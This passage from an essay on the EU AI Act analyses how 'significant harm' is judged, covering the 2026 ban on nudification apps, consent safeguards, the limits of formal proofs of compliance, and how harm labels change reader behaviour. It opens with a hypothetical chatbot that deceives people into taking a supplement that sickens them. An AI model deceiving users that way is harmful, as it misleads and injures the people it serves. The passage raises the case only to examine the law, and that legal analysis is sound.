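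Suppose a chatbot deceives people into taking a supplement that makes them queasy for forty minutes. The Commission treats "temporary discomfort" as a minor harm, below the threshold. But the same effect might be significant for children, or if it happened often. If a million adults were queasy once each, the guidelines would support arguments both that the harm meets the threshold and that it doesn't, because they treat the number of people affected as relevant but also require the effect on each individual to be "material and significant".

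Even the full list of injuries would not settle whether the company broke the law. To judge whether harm was "reasonably likely", the European Commission also considers whether the company could have foreseen it and took appropriate measures against it. Two companies could run the same chatbot and injure the same number of people, and only one might be liable. The verdict depends on more than the chatbot, as it did with the agent that forwarded the same email at two companies.

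The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission expects authorities to assess each case individually and plans to review the guidelines regularly. If Hart was right, the court will partly create the meaning of "significant harm" as it decides cases.

The list of bans has already changed once. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left the term "significant harm" unchanged but added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Lawmakers attributed the change to "technological and societal developments", including the widespread use of "nudification" apps. The regulation entered into force in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The new ban took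 effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), and the Commission's *AI Act* overview now lists nine prohibited practices.

Consent is an institutional fact, so the ban can cover one of two identical images but not the other. This problem led Narayanan and Kapoor to withdraw the example. The amendment requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit. For systems built to make intimate images, the European Union expects safeguards that let people collect and demonstrate consent, which in effect adds the missing context to the input. Context matters even for child sexual abuse material, because some authorized work is exempt, such as criminal proceedings and testing whether a system complies with the ban.

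Companies that sell general image generators must provide "reasonable and adequate" safeguards if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result. Under the regulation, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. As the state of the art improves, safeguards that were adequate in 2026 may stop being adequate, even if the law doesn't change.

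### What a proof of compliance could show

An argument that a system complies with Article 5 has two parts:

1. The program satisfies some exact specification S.
2. Any program that satisfies S, used as this one is, complies with the law on date t.

Mathematicians can prove the first part. For an image generator, S might be that the program never releases an image that its classifier labels as nude unless the input includes a digitally signed consent form. A proof of this would cover every input, which testing cannot do.

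The second part is a legal judgment. The proof can't show that the classifier recognizes every realistic nude image, or that the person signed the form freely. For the older bans, someone would have to define "significant harm" exactly, and the Court of Justice might later reject that definition. Such a ruling would refute the second part but not the first. A company that keeps the two parts separate can at least see which one a ruling affects.

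The first part also has limits. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) treats compliance with a policy as an exact property of encoded behavior. Hasan proves that any fixed verifier that never approves a violation can't certify cases above some level of Kolmogorov complexity, even when they comply. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it. This result also takes the policy as given, so it doesn't establish whether the policy matches the law.

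A company can comply with the new ban, however, without the kind of perfect checker that Brennan's argument rules out, because the drafters ask for safeguards that make the images sufficiently unlikely. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, expect companies to rely on algorithms that run throughout a system's life and keep steering it toward compliance as conditions change. These algorithms suit a harm predicate tied to a date better than a single certificate would, provided that somebody updates them when the law changes.

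### Labels that change what they describe

Judging whether something is harmful can also change the facts being judged. The philosopher Ian Hacking described looping effects, in which people respond to how others classify them, and their new behavior changes what the classification has to describe. For example, patients who learn that they have a certain disorder may start to understand their experiences differently and behave accordingly. Similarly, if a chatbot gives more restricted answers to users it labels as minors, teenagers who notice this may start to write like adults, and the signs the chatbot relied on will no longer identify them.

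A label on an output can have a faster effect. Suppose a page of advice about combining two medicines is accurate but omits a rare interaction. If a regulator certifies it as harmless, readers trust it and a few of them are poisoned. If the regulator marks it as harmful, readers ask a pharmacist first and nobody is hurt. Four cases are possible when every output must carry one of the two labels:

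| Output | If certified harmless | If marked harmful | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number 7 | harmless | harmless | "harmless" |
| Command to release chlorine into a crowded hall | harmful | harmful | "harmful" |
| Joke that offends only if officials condemn it | harmless | harmful | either |
| Advice that omits a rare interaction | harmful | harmless | neither |

In the last row, the regulator is in the same position as T in Strachey's proof, because whichever answer it gives is wrong. But the cause here is how readers react, so a halting oracle wouldn't help. Similarly, the warnings around the false answer about Mark Walters helped persuade the court that it was not defamatory, and a certificate of accuracy might have led to the opposite ruling.

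The regulator can avoid this problem by keeping its verdict private and blocking the page or having someone correct it. It could also publish a probability instead of a yes or no. In the 1950s, economists studied whether a public forecast could be right if people react to it. Suppose that when the regulator publishes a risk p, the actual risk to a reader is 0.3 − 0.2p, because a higher figure makes readers more careful. If it publishes 0, the risk is 0.3, and if it publishes 0.3, the risk is 0.24. But if it publishes 0.25, the risk is 0.25. A correct figure always exists if the actual risk changes continuously with the published one. To find it, the regulator has to know how readers will react, and their reactions may change once they have seen how often such labels are right.
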